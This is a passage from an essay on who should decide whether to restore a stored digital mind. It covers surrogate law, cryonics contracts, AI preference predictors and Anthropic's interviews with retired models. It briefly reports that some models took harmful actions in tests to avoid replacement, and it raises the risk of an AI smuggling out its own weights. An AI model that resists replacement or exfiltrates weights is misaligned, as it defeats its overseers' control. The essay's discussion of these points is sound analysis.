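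Some states relax these rules when a patient has nobody else to decide for them. Mississippi lets care-home staff decide as a last resort for patients in state-operated facilities, according to FindLaw. In Utah, if staff at a health care institution can't find a surrogate, the professional in charge may designate a willing physician to decide, according to Counsel Stack. Most stored people will eventually have nobody else to decide for them, so a similar exception for custodians would eventually apply to most of them.

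None of these laws mentions companies that store minds. A custodian couldn't be a default surrogate under the Uniform Act, which lists only individuals, but one of the custodian's employees could apply. New York's condition about friendship could help exclude a technician who grew fond of Ines while looking after her file for twenty years and reading her messages, because that attachment would have begun with the job. If Ines's niece worked for the custodian, she could still qualify as a relative, provided she took no part in the technical work.

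A law that forbids the custodian to decide may not be enough if the custodian controls access to the person. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* (Chattopadhyay, Karel and Wendler, 2026) reports that twelve states and the federal prison system forbid prison officials to act as surrogates for prisoners who lack capacity. Yet at one academic medical centre, officials took part in about half of the medical decisions for such patients, and in about a third of those cases they were the main surrogate. Doctors sometimes asked officials to approve a decision even though no law required it.

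Because of conflicts of interest, prison officials may choose aggressive treatment that the patient wouldn't want, to avoid a lawsuit, or refuse expensive treatment because the prison pays for it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also point out that officials rarely know how a prisoner lived before prison or what he valued.

Prisons exist partly to punish, so the comparison is unfair to a company that Ines may have chosen herself. But restoration technicians could easily fall into the same habit as the doctors and ask the custodian for permission because it controls the building and the file.

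### Alcor's contract and its mission

Alcor's contract with its members shows how little a custodian may owe the people it stores. Alcor promises in its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* to make good-faith efforts to follow the choices a member records when she joins, but it keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to comply. It can change the terms with thirty days' notice. If it can't continue to care for her, it can pass her to an organisation with different policies, whose good faith it does not guarantee. Unless it commits wilful misconduct, it can stop preserving her, whatever she said she wanted.

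Under the Uniform Act, a surrogate is a fiduciary and must put the patient's wishes and interests first. Alcor's members agree in their contract that Alcor owes them no such duty and is not their trustee. The contract also gives outsiders no rights, so a friend who thought Alcor was neglecting someone would have trouble enforcing it.

Alcor has good reasons to protect itself. Its procedures are experimental, costs may rise after a member dies, and relatives sometimes sue. If one lawsuit bankrupted Alcor, everyone in its care would be at risk. If it runs out of money to preserve a member, it promises 90 days' notice to contacts she named, or to others such as her next of kin, in case they can help. But it has no obligation to hand over her body to anyone who claims it.

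Alcor's terms mention revival mostly in disclaimers. Alcor doesn't promise that it will ever be able to revive anybody, and it warns that future laws may not allow it. No clause settles who would decide whether to revive a member, or how. The contract defines Alcor's procedures as preparing for preservation, carrying it out and keeping the person preserved, so even the clause about discretion may not cover waking someone. Unless a court or a new law intervened, Alcor would probably decide in practice, because it has sole control of the body.

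Merkle's article suggests how such an organisation would decide. The third part of Alcor's mission is to restore "all patients in Alcor's care" to health and reintegrate them into society. He admits that Alcor had historically ignored this part, and wants the cryonics community to revive its friends and loved ones as quickly and reliably as possible. Investors could provide some of the money to develop the repair technology, and they would expect a return.

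The organisation's mission of reviving its members is probably right for most of them. Someone who completes the paperwork, arranges the funding and pays dues for years has given strong evidence that she wants revival. But she may not want every kind. A member who expected doctors to repair her body might refuse to live as an emulation.

The word "all" is more worrying if the person gave no view, because it includes people who would have refused. The mission would include Ted Williams even if the disputed note that kept him at Alcor didn't reflect his wishes.

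People who work for such an organisation are also likely to share its hopes. Most practitioners in McKenzie and colleagues' survey leaned towards thinking that an optimal emulation would be genuine revival. If one of them had to guess what Ines wanted, projecting their own view onto her would bias them towards restoring her. An archive that kept backups purely as family records might attract staff with the opposite bias, who would be just as sincere in deciding to leave her in storage.

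### Anthropic's interviews with retired models

An AI developer can ask a model what it wants before storing it. In November 2025, in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it uses significantly in-house from then on. It gave four reasons:

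- In tests, some models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced.
- Some users value particular models.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record their preferences, though it did not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed mostly neutral sentiments about its retirement. It asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

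Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model said it was at peace with its retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. It also wanted to keep exploring subjects it cared about and to share its writing without waiting for a user's question. The interviewers suggested a blog, and it agreed. Anthropic planned to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months and to review but not edit them.

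Anthropic also kept Opus 3 available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. It chose this model because users loved it and researchers found it interesting, and it did not promise to do the same for other models. Keeping models available is expensive, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models a company serves.

Anthropic did more than it had promised, and nobody required it to. But a support page and a blog cost little, so they are little evidence of how the company would respond to an expensive request from a model. Neither announcement includes the models' views on running again after years in storage, which a surrogate would most need to know. Opus 3 has continued to run, so nobody has yet had to decide whether to restore it.

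If a developer retired a model without interviewing it, the developer could still load the weights and ask it. Nobody can ask Ines without restoring her. If the model has a mind, asking it also means running that mind again, though for a model that starts each conversation afresh, this might be one more conversation among millions. The weights don't change in storage, so a late interview could be almost as informative as an early one. We can infer very little from the model's earlier silence, since nobody asked it.

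### What supporters and critics think

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, calls Anthropic's commitments excellent first steps, beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. He worries that later models will learn how developers treated earlier ones and behave accordingly, so he thinks developers should cooperate with models even if they are unsure whether the models matter morally. He also notes a weakness, that the promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does. The company could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it failed.

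Several people Mowshowitz quotes distrusted Sonnet 3.6's neutral answers. One suggested using trusted outside interviewers, because recent Claude models seemed more reserved with Anthropic's employees. Another reported that the model had reacted to news of its retirement like someone who had just received a fatal diagnosis. Mowshowitz would welcome a wider range of interviews, but he doubts that the version these users met is any more real than the one Anthropic met. An interviewer can lead a model to give dramatic answers as easily as calm ones.

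Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, favours archiving weights but can't take seriously the idea that Claude 3 Opus has morally relevant preferences about its retirement. He describes current models as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers". If he is right, the interviews are harmless but pointless as a way to protect the model, though the other reasons for keeping the weights still apply.

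Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to preserve model weights. A company might discover, months after releasing a model, that it can help people build biological weapons. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because thieves might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. This is a good objection to an unconditional promise. It also applies to human backups, although a stored human would rarely be so dangerous. A custodian should be able to ask for an exception, but someone else should check the evidence, because the custodian could use danger as an excuse to delete a file that is expensive to store.

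### When the custodian shaped the preference

Anthropic also trained the models it interviewed. In its 2025 commitments, Anthropic describes training models to relate to replacement "in more positive ways" as part of the solution to their resistance. Such training may be sensible for safety, but it weakens the interviews as evidence, because when a model trained to accept retirement says that it does, its answer mainly shows that the training worked.

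The essay *Model weight preservation* considers the opposite case, in which a developer trains a model to want its weights preserved, preserves them, and claims to have given the model what it wanted. The essay grants that satisfying a model's preferences may be good for the model and help it cooperate with people. But the developer could just as well train the model to want two and two to make four, and then satisfy that preference without doing anything.

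A developer may train a model on the same question it later asks the model, and may save money if the model gives a particular answer. Other people shape human preferences too, and Ines's surrogate should respect her views about death even though her parents and church influenced them. But her parents didn't choose those views to reduce a storage bill, and she spent decades among people who disagreed with them.

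Training produced whatever preferences the model has, so an outsider can't check them against earlier ones. The outsider can still ask whether the developer trained the model on this particular question, whether the model's answer suits the developer, and whether the model keeps that answer after being shown good arguments on both sides. *Model weight preservation* recommends that interviewers first give the model a balanced overview of how keeping its weights might or might not help it survive.

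In an example the essay cites, two philosophers, Goldstein and Lederman, asked an instance of Claude about its ability to end conversations. At first it planned to use the option sometimes. After they pointed out the difference between the model and a single running instance, which might cease to exist when a conversation ends, the instance became concerned that nobody had obtained its informed consent. One conversation is weak evidence, but it shows how much an answer can depend on what the interviewer mentions.

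A custodian could interfere with a human backup as well. If it edited Ines's file so that she woke up grateful, her gratitude would not be evidence that restoring her was right. One safeguard is to compute a digital fingerprint of the file on the day of the scan and deposit it with a court. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Before Ines is restored, an independent engineer could check that the file still matches it.

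### Separating storage from the decision

The simplest way to handle these conflicts is to pay one organisation to store Ines and give someone else the power to decide. Several existing arrangements could do this.

A trustee could hold the storage money and the legal rights to the file, and hire the custodian as a contractor. Unlike Alcor under its terms, the trustee would owe loyalty to Ines. It could inspect the archive, change custodians and refuse to pay for bad work. But a trustee that earned a yearly fee for as long as she was stored would have a reason never to wake her, so its total pay shouldn't depend on whether she is woken. Someone would also have to oversee the trustee, because Ines can't complain while she is stored.

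An outside committee could include doctors, lawyers, engineers and members of the public. For prisoners treated in prison who have no surrogate, Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer that local clinicians or hospital ethics committees decide, rather than prison staff. They acknowledge that a committee has no caring relationship with the patient and probably doesn't know what he wanted, but it is free of the prison's conflicts of interest. A committee for stored minds would gain experience from many cases, which a single family can't. It shouldn't depend on the custodian for income, and the custodian shouldn't be able to choose between committees, because it would take its cases to the one most likely to agree with it.

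A court is slower and more expensive, but it can demand the custodian's records, hear witnesses under oath and issue an order that everyone has to obey. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that public guardians are overburdened and may choose treatment to avoid legal trouble. A judge should therefore decide about restoration after hearing an advocate for Ines, rather than appoint a public guardian to decide.

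The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposed a guardian for new digital minds in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She asks how anyone can ethically test software that might produce a conscious copy of a person, when the copy can't consent before it exists. She answers that a medical review board, a lawyer or a specially certified psychiatrist could consent for it. The guardian must have the copy's best interests in mind and must not care mainly about whether the experiment succeeds.

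Rothblatt also wants approval in stages. Developers would build the reasoning, feelings and memories separately, and connect them only after a review. The first test would activate a small part of the mind for a short time, and the guardian would allow longer tests only if earlier ones caused no pain or fear. If something went wrong, developers would put the copy into a "sleep-mode".

Rothblatt's plan suits research on the first emulations better than the decision about Ines. It assumes that engineers can separate a mind into parts and tell from their instruments whether anyone is suffering, and nobody knows whether they can. A review board can judge whether a test is safe, but it can't learn from that whether Ines wanted to return. Rothblatt argues that someone who asks for a copy of herself has consented to it, but Ines never asked. Rothblatt's rule about the guardian's loyalty still applies,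 and it would exclude the custodian's research staff from serving as guardian.

In the IEET essay, Rothblatt also predicted that the first conscious copies would appear with little or no formal protection, because regulators would see them as "just code". If she is right, custodians will make the first decisions about restoration by default, before any court regards a stored mind as a person it should protect.

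Encryption could provide some protection in the meantime. Ines's trustee could encrypt the file and divide the key among three holders, such as the trustee, a court and her family, so that any two could unlock it together. The custodian would hold no part of the key, so it could not run her on its own. If each holder had a 2% chance of losing their part over twenty years, and the losses were independent, the chance that too few parts remained to unlock the file would be about 0.12%, compared with 2% if a single holder had the whole key. Encryption would protect her only if the custodian had not already kept an unencrypted copy.

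For Ines, a combination seems best. The custodian would store the file and report on its condition, a trustee would control the money and handle routine matters, and a court would have to approve restoration or deletion. This would be too expensive for millions of stored people, so in that case outside committees could handle the clear cases and send disputed ones to a judge.

### What the consent should exclude

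Permission to restore Ines should not be permission to do anything else with her. A court that approves it should set limits that her relatives, the trustee and the custodian cannot waive:

- The custodian may run only one copy of her. Only Ines can agree to another, once she is awake and has capacity.
- Nobody may make her work, even to repay the cost of restoring her. Otherwise the custodian could wake her with a debt she never agreed to and use it to control her.
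- Engineers may repair damage to the file, but they must record each repair and keep the original. They may not change her character, remove her objections or alter the speed at which she runs.
- Researchers may run the tests needed to wake her safely, but no other experiments.
- The custodian may not sell or publish the file. Mowshowitz remarks that if he were an upload, he wouldn't want his own weights made public, because of what strangers might do with them.

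Ines could decide all of this for herself after waking, so nobody needs to decide it for her beforehand. A custodian that says it can't afford to restore people unless they work should raise the money some other way or leave her in storage. Waiting will usually harm her much less than waking up in debt to the company that runs her.

The rule against copying for labour is harder to apply to a model such as Opus 3, because it was built to serve customers through many running instances. If good evidence emerged that such models have minds, a developer that wanted to bring one back into service would need to ask it about the work as well as about running again. Somebody independent of the developer should conduct that interview.

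## Could an AI model of the person decide?

Everyone who might decide for Ines could gain or lose by the decision, including the company that stores her. A preference predictor is software that estimates what a person would choose when nobody can ask her. It has no financial or emotional stake in the decision, and it could search all twenty years of her messages, which her daughter may never finish reading. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) reported that no hospital had yet used such a system on real patients, so the evidence comes from prototypes.

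### How the predictors work

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor of patients' treatment preferences based on population data. Its builders would ask many people which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses, and record characteristics such as their age. They would then use a statistical model to find how those characteristics relate to the answers. When a patient lost the capacity to decide, her doctor would enter her characteristics and medical situation, and the predictor would estimate how likely someone like her was to want the treatment. A surrogate who starts from opinion surveys about uploading is making a crude version of the same estimate without the statistical model.

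Critics objected that this method bases a decision about one patient on what other people want. In reply, the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor in 2024. It starts with a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. The predictor's builders then fine-tune the model by training it further on things the patient wrote, such as emails, blog posts and messages. This makes it more likely to produce the words she used and the opinions she expressed. Finally, somebody describes the decision to the model and asks what she would want.

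Other developers want the user to help train the predictor while she is well. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a Singapore project that takes users through structured scenarios to learn how they weigh things like longevity, comfort, independence and being a burden. Users can answer directly about choices that their emails may never mention.

### How accurate are they?

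In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer their critics and review the evidence so far. Rid and Wendler are co-authors, so the people who invented both tools are defending them. The team had not finished a detailed prototype of its own, but two of its critics, Starke and Jox, had helped build a similar tool with a different machine-learning method. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, about the same as the 68% average for human surrogates.

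Earp and colleagues place more hope in an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who used long interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The participants took a social survey twice, two weeks apart, and did not always give the same answers. The simulations predicted their answers about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. The review suggests that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most human surrogates achieve, but the simulations got fewer than 85% of the answers right.

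A similar project, Twin-2K-500, suggests how large the difference is. It collected over 500 answers from each person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the project's simulations had an average accuracy of 71.7%. This was 87.7% of the score people achieved when repeating their own answers, so people must have scored about 82%. If the people in the Stanford experiment were equally consistent, their simulations would have been about 70% accurate.

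Personal data may also add less than one would expect. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulations that used rich data about each person scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. Simulations with no personal data scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The rich data made the simulations only modestly better at telling people apart. Most of the questions in these projects were not about medicine. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that language models can predict the average patient's treatment choices with about 70% accuracy, but say it is unclear whether they can predict what individuals with differing preferences would choose.

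In a 2025 study by Sim, Quek and colleagues, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 15 people in Singapore trained a system called ACPAgent to decide for them about resuscitation. Participants entered what they valued in daily life, their goals for their care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each one, they made their own choice before seeing the system's recommendation and reasons, then said whether they agreed. Their answers went into the system's instructions for the next scenario.

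Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. But the system had matched their first choices only 56 times, or about 75%. In nine of the 19 cases where it recommended the opposite, the participant said after reading its reasons that the recommendation matched what she wanted. The reasons may have helped those people understand their own values better, or a fluent explanation may simply have persuaded them. A fluent explanation of what a mother wanted could persuade her daughter just as easily, and the mother can't correct her.

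It would be hard to use a tool like ACPAgent to decide for Ines, because people have to train it by answering dilemmas while they still can. Someone who has worked through dilemmas about her own future has already done much of the work of writing a directive. Ines left no directive, and she may never have considered such a dilemma.

None of these figures measures accuracy in predicting whether people would want to be restored. Even a high figure could mean little, because it depends on how people's answers are distributed. If 25% of people would want restoration, a program that predicted "no" for everyone would be right 75% of the time without using any information about them. A useful test would compare a predictor with that program and report the predictor's accuracy separately for people who wanted restoration and people who did not.

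Researchers could run such a test on people who store a backup and do leave a directive. They would hide the directive, give the predictor everything else the person wrote, and compare its prediction with the directive. The result would still somewhat overstate the predictor's accuracy for Ines, because people who write directives have usually thought about the subject, and their other messages probably contain more about it than hers do.

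### Is a predictor either unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) fails whether or not the patient's messages show what she wanted. If they do, her family can read them and doesn't need a model to imitate them. If they don't, the model still answers, but it fills the gap with patterns from its general training, so the family gets a guess about people in general that looks like evidence about her.

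Fine-tuning can also make good evidence worse because, as Marchegiani points out, it discards the date of a message, who received it and whether the writer was joking. In her example, Alice spent most of her life in a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this to her family. She later told a close friend that she had doubts, but kept them from her family because she feared their judgement. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view she stated most often.

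The same thing could happen to Ines. Suppose she wrote two hundred cheerful messages before the scan about wanting to see the next century, and three at 59 saying that one life was enough. A model trained on all of them would probably predict that she wanted restoration. A person who read the three late messages would see that she wrote them to someone she trusted, after nursing a dying friend, during a period the backup does not cover.

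Earp and colleagues' review, accepted two months before Marchegiani's article, answers a very similar objection from Starke and Jox, who worried that a model would fall back on the views most common in its original training. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem. Builders can decide how strongly the personal text changes the model, and only experiments will show how well that works. They also suggest a predictor could give reasons for people to check, such as a dated email in which the patient said she would never want to live in a certain state.

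That second suggestion gives Marchegiani most of what she wants. The family would have to look for the email anyway, because language models sometimes invent their sources, and once somebody has found it, the family can rely on the email itself.

A better reply to Marchegiani is that evidence often falls between her two cases. Perhaps none of Ines's messages mention restoration, but hundreds show how she coped with moving abroad, losing a job and living alone. No single message would settle whether to restore her, but a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. To do so, it would need information about other people, specifically how those who cope well with such changes tend to feel about being restored, and nobody has that information yet. A language model would have to rely on fiction about uploading and on what enthusiasts write online.

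Researchers might have better data in Ines's time, because thousands of people may already have been restored and could be asked whether they were glad. But the sample would be biased, because surrogates would mostly have restored people who seemed likely to want it. A predictor trained on the restored people's answers would therefore underestimate how many people still in storage would object.

Marchegiani proposes software that searches the messages instead of imitating their author. It divides them into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with a statement for the decision and a statement against it, then finds the passages closest to each. The family sees the patient's exact words, with the date, the context and a link to the original. A search for Ines's views on restoration could find "I'd hate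 to outlive everyone who knows me", even though the sentence doesn't mention a backup.

This suits Ines's case better than a fine-tuned model, but it has weaknesses. If the software shows the ten closest passages on each side, two hundred messages in favour and ten against could look evenly balanced, so it should also show how many it found on each side. The software could also reveal secrets, such as an affair, to the people she hid them from. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. Ines's independent advocate could do this.

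### Would an accurate prediction respect her autonomy?

According to Marchegiani, Marco Annoni argues that following a predictor would not respect a patient's autonomy even if the predictor were always right. Autonomy, he says, is about taking part in the decision as well as getting the treatment one would have picked. In his view, a preference has the authority of the patient's own choice only if she expressed it through "some specific act of self-determination", such as signing a directive. Funer and Hempeler, in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, argue more mildly that following a person's deliberate statements respects autonomy better than following even very accurate predictions. They would rather use AI to help people plan ahead.

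Earp and colleagues reply that a personalised predictor is connected to the patient's values because it draws on what she said and did. They also hold that her preferences deserve at least some weight, whether or not respect for autonomy is the only thing that matters. They point out that decades of campaigns for planning ahead have persuaded few people to write directives. A predictor might help by drafting a directive for a person to correct and sign while she still can.

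Annoni is right that a prediction is not a decision by Ines. But her daughter's guess isn't one either, so his objection gives no reason to prefer the daughter to the software. It does count against treating a prediction as Ines's consent. If the software gives a 90% chance that she would have agreed, her surrogate has strong evidence of her wishes, but she still hasn't consented. The surrogate is responsible for restoring her and can't shift that responsibility to her by citing the software.

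A predictor's builders also have to decide what it should predict. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether that should be the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If a patient refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, they would not want the predictor to recommend against intravenous drugs for her.

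That seems sensible for needles, but it is much harder to apply to restoration. Suppose Ines was terrified of existing inside a machine. A builder who considered this a phobia would train the predictor to ignore it, while one who considered it a conviction about what makes a life worth living would train the predictor to treat it as decisive. The two predictors could give opposite results from the same messages, and the family might never learn that anyone had made this choice. The builders should therefore publish their choice, and a court should be able to overrule it.

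### Whose values fill the gaps?

A predictor can be accurate on average and still be bad for particular groups of people. Ahmad gives the example of do-not-resuscitate orders, which Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A predictor trained on hospital records could learn to use a patient's race as a shortcut. If its builders forced it to recommend these orders equally often for every group, it might override real differences in what people want. Wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation is also more serious than the opposite error, because doctors can review a decision to treat but can't reverse a death.

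Predictions could also be worse for minorities because the training data contains less about people like them. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of stored people come from a majority culture, and the predictor is right about 84% of them but only 44% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy would be 80%, and a developer who published only that figure would hide that the predictor does worse than a coin toss for the minority.

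Earp and colleagues accept that builders would need to adapt predictors to different cultures, and cite a proposal to do so for Chinese medicine. They also argue that fairness can count in favour of predictors. Some patients have no relatives or friends, and without a predictor, nobody may have any idea what they would have wanted. These patients are especially vulnerable, so the review calls for safeguards but would not deny them the tool.

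This is a reasonable answer for a patient who left plenty of writing. Ahmad also expects models based on a patient's own data to do much better than models of populations. But while Ines left twenty years of messages, a man of her age who disliked writing might have left only a few hundred texts about train times. The less personal evidence there is, the more the prediction depends on other people's views. His prediction would mostly describe people who write a lot, but it would be presented as confidently as hers.

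People with traditional religious views are more likely to disapprove of uploading, and for some of them an unwanted restoration would be a very serious wrong. If the predictor learned about uploading mainly from enthusiasts, it would be most likely to give a mistaken "yes" for the people whom that mistake would hurt most. Before anyone uses it, an independent tester should measure its accuracy separately for such groups. Surrogates should ignore its predictions about members of any group for which it is inaccurate or untested.

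### Chris Pelkey's courtroom statement

A predictor that learned from Ines's messages could also answer in her style and, with recordings, in her voice. A criminal case in Arizona shows how a lifelike voice can affect listeners, even when a relative has written every word.

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Chris Pelkey, a 37-year-old stranger, at a traffic light in November 2021. Arizona lets a victim's family address the judge before sentencing. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, spent two years trying to write her own statement, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Road rage victim 'speaks' via AI at his killer's sentencing*. Then she decided the judge should hear from her brother. She wrote a script, and her husband and his friend animated a single photograph of him and copied his voice from a video clip, according to ABC News' *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing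 in Arizona*.

The family was open about using AI. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that the avatar began by telling the court it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It then told Horcasitas that the two men could probably have been friends in another life, and that it believed in forgiveness.

Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video and called it genuine, according to ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*. He told the family he heard "his obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas", and said this fitted the character others had described. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years in prison, although prosecutors had asked for nine.

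Wales later said at a Harvard panel that she had deliberately not written that her brother forgave Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether he would have (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). She also said that she had left out anything she wasn't sure of and had tried to keep her own anger out of the script. Lang, the judge, knew that the family had made the video, and at one point described it as Pelkey speaking from his heart "as you saw it". But he still credited Pelkey himself with forgiving his killer, based on the script.

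In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. The judges described the video as a depiction of Pelkey's thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). They held that it was not reliable enough for a judge to use, even at sentencing, where the rules of evidence are looser than at trial. They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video. Prosecutors have asked the state's Supreme Court to reverse the ruling.

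Wales chose the words and the AI supplied the face and voice, so the case is no evidence about whether predictors are accurate. It does show that a familiar voice can make a relative's opinion sound like testimony from the dead person, even to an experienced judge who knows how the recording was made. Wales also seems to have been unusually careful, since she wanted the longest possible prison sentence but did not make the avatar ask for it. Ines's daughter might be less restrained if she could make her mother's voice ask to be woken up.

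Marchegiani makes a similar point about predictors. If a predictor imitates the patient's style, her family may believe a baseless answer because it sounds like her, and even a well-founded answer can distress them. Marchegiani notes that a second program could easily rewrite the output in neutral language. A court deciding about Ines should require this rewriting. It should also apply the Arizona court's distinction by admitting real recordings of Ines but no new speech in her voice.

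### Evidence, tie-breaker or decider?

Earp and colleagues want the personalised predictor to inform human surrogates, who would remain responsible for the decision. Families would be free not to use it unless the patient was known to have wanted it. Others have suggested using predictors to settle family disputes, and several participants in Sim and colleagues' study imagined an AI system with legal authority to speak for them. A predictor might be good enough for one of these roles but not another.

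Software would be useful as a source of evidence in Ines's case even if it were only moderately accurate. It could find the three messages from when she was 59, which her daughter might have missed or preferred not to mention. It could also show that a remark the son relies on came from a conversation about a film. The surrogate should write down their own estimate, then ask for the passages, and then ask for a prediction. Sim and colleagues could tell that the system's reasons had swayed some participants only because everyone had made a choice before seeing them.

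A prediction could also help the surrogate judge Ines's best interests, since the English test takes her past wishes and values into account. But the surrogate must not count the same messages twice, first as evidence that she would refuse and then as separate evidence that she would be unhappy.

The predictor would have to perform much better to be used as a tie-breaker. Earp and colleagues quote a group of critics led by Nikola Biller-Andorno, who argue that a predictor should clearly outperform human surrogates before anyone uses it to settle their disputes. Suppose Ines's daughter says yes, her son says no, and they are equally reliable, so their answers cancel out. With a prior of 25%, the fact that she was scanned raises the probability that she wanted restoration to 33% if scanning was free and routine, or to 86% if it was expensive and unpleasant. The table shows how a prediction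 would change these figures, assuming that its errors are independent of the other evidence and that the predictor is equally accurate about people who did and did not want restoration.

| Probability before the prediction | After a "yes" from a predictor that is right 70.6% of the time | After a "yes" from an imaginary one that is right 80% of the time | After a "no" from the 70.6% predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
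| 33% | 55% | 67% | 17% |
| 86% | 94% | 96% | 71% |

If the prediction were used as a casting vote to break a tie between relatives, a "yes" would restore Ines in every case. But a surrogate who needed to be 75% sure would refuse in the top row, even with the more accurate predictor. A tie between relatives doesn't mean that the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced. The surrogate should therefore weigh the prediction with the other evidence, as they would a statement from an old friend, and then apply the threshold.

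The figures in the table are also too favourable to the predictor. If it learned from the same messages that the relatives read, its errors will overlap with theirs. Its general training also already includes what most people think about uploading. Its answer may also depend on how the question is worded. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out that irrelevant features of a question, such as politeness, can change a language model's answer. The daughter might ask whether Ines would like to see her family again, while the son might ask whether Ines would agree to run on a company's servers. An independent person should ask the question in many ways, and the surrogate should disregard the prediction if the answers keep changing.

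The argument for giving a predictor authority is strongest when a person has nobody left. The predictor would not tire of the case or inherit anything, and it could treat thousands of stored people consistently. It might also predict Ines's wishes more accurately than a public guardian who never met her.

Even a perfect predictor would only estimate the probability that the person wanted to be restored. Somebody would still have to decide how much worse it is to wake an unwilling person than to leave a willing one in storage. If the software applied a threshold, its builders would have made that decision for everyone. A consistent mistake would also affect thousands of people in the same way, whereas separate families would at least make different mistakes. If a court asked for the reasons behind a prediction, the software's explanation might not describe what led to the prediction.

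The participants in Sim and colleagues' study could have given their system authority to decide for them. They trained it, saw its recommendations and could correct them. Some wanted it to defend their wishes if their families disagreed, and some wanted a human to approve whatever it decided. If Ines had trained such a system and signed a statement saying her family should follow it, they would have good reason to do so, because she would have chosen it to decide for her. She never did this, so any power a predictor had over her would come from her family or a court rather than from her.

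If a stored person has no family, the advocate should use the software to search the person's messages and report the findings to the court or panel that decides. Someone independent of the custodian should run the software, because the custodian could otherwise choose which messages it was trained on.

### A predictor built from the backup

Ines left a detailed record of her brain, whereas patients leave only traces of their minds in what they write and say. If engineers could read the record, they might learn what she thought about restoration even if she never told anyone. The options differ in how much of her mind they would run.

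Engineers might be able to extract particular memories from the file without running it. They might find that she read the consent form carefully, or that she lay awake the night before the scan hoping to come back. Extracting memories this way would create no experiences, and it could provide far better evidence than her messages. However, nobody knows whether it will ever be possible. A brain does not store memories as labelled sentences, and running the file may be the only way to find out what a pattern of connections means.

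It would also be an extreme invasion of privacy. Ines chose what to write in her messages, but she couldn't choose what the scan recorded. A court could limit the search to memories about restoration, but engineers may have to look through many others to find them. The court should consider her messages first and allow a search of the file only if the messages leave the question open and the search has a real prospect of answering it.

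Engineers could go further and run the parts of the file involved in memory and judgement, then ask them questions. The more of Ines they included, the better the answers would probably be. A language model trained on her messages can only predict how she would react to her husband's remarriage, while a process that contained her love for him, her pride and her sense of humour might react as she would. But those traits would also make the process likely to have feelings of its own.

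The most accurate predictor would be the whole emulation, told everything about the new world and given time to think. Running it would mean waking Ines, or somebody just like her, and telling her that her husband has married again. The engineers would have restored her to find out whether they should, even if they called it a query. If she said no, or if they stopped the program once they had their answer, they would have woken her, questioned her and then switched her off.

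Even a short run is a restoration, so her surrogate should need the same evidence to approve it as for any other restoration. A short run might do little harm, particularly if she remained calm and could choose to continue, and it may sometimes be a good way to restore a person. But without the same evidence requirement, a custodian could wake her repeatedly, word the question differently each time, and describe all of it as research into her preferences.

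Nobody knows how detailed a predictor must be before it is a mind. A usable rule would require a court's permission to read Ines's file, to protect her privacy, and the same approval as restoring her to run any part of it that could plausibly think or feel. This would rule out some harmless tests, but Ines can usually wait, and wrongly allowing a test could make her suffer during a procedure meant to protect her.

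Even a perfect model built from the backup would predict only what the woman would have said at 58, when she was scanned. The backup doesn't include the three messages she wrote at 59, so her surrogate would still have to read them.
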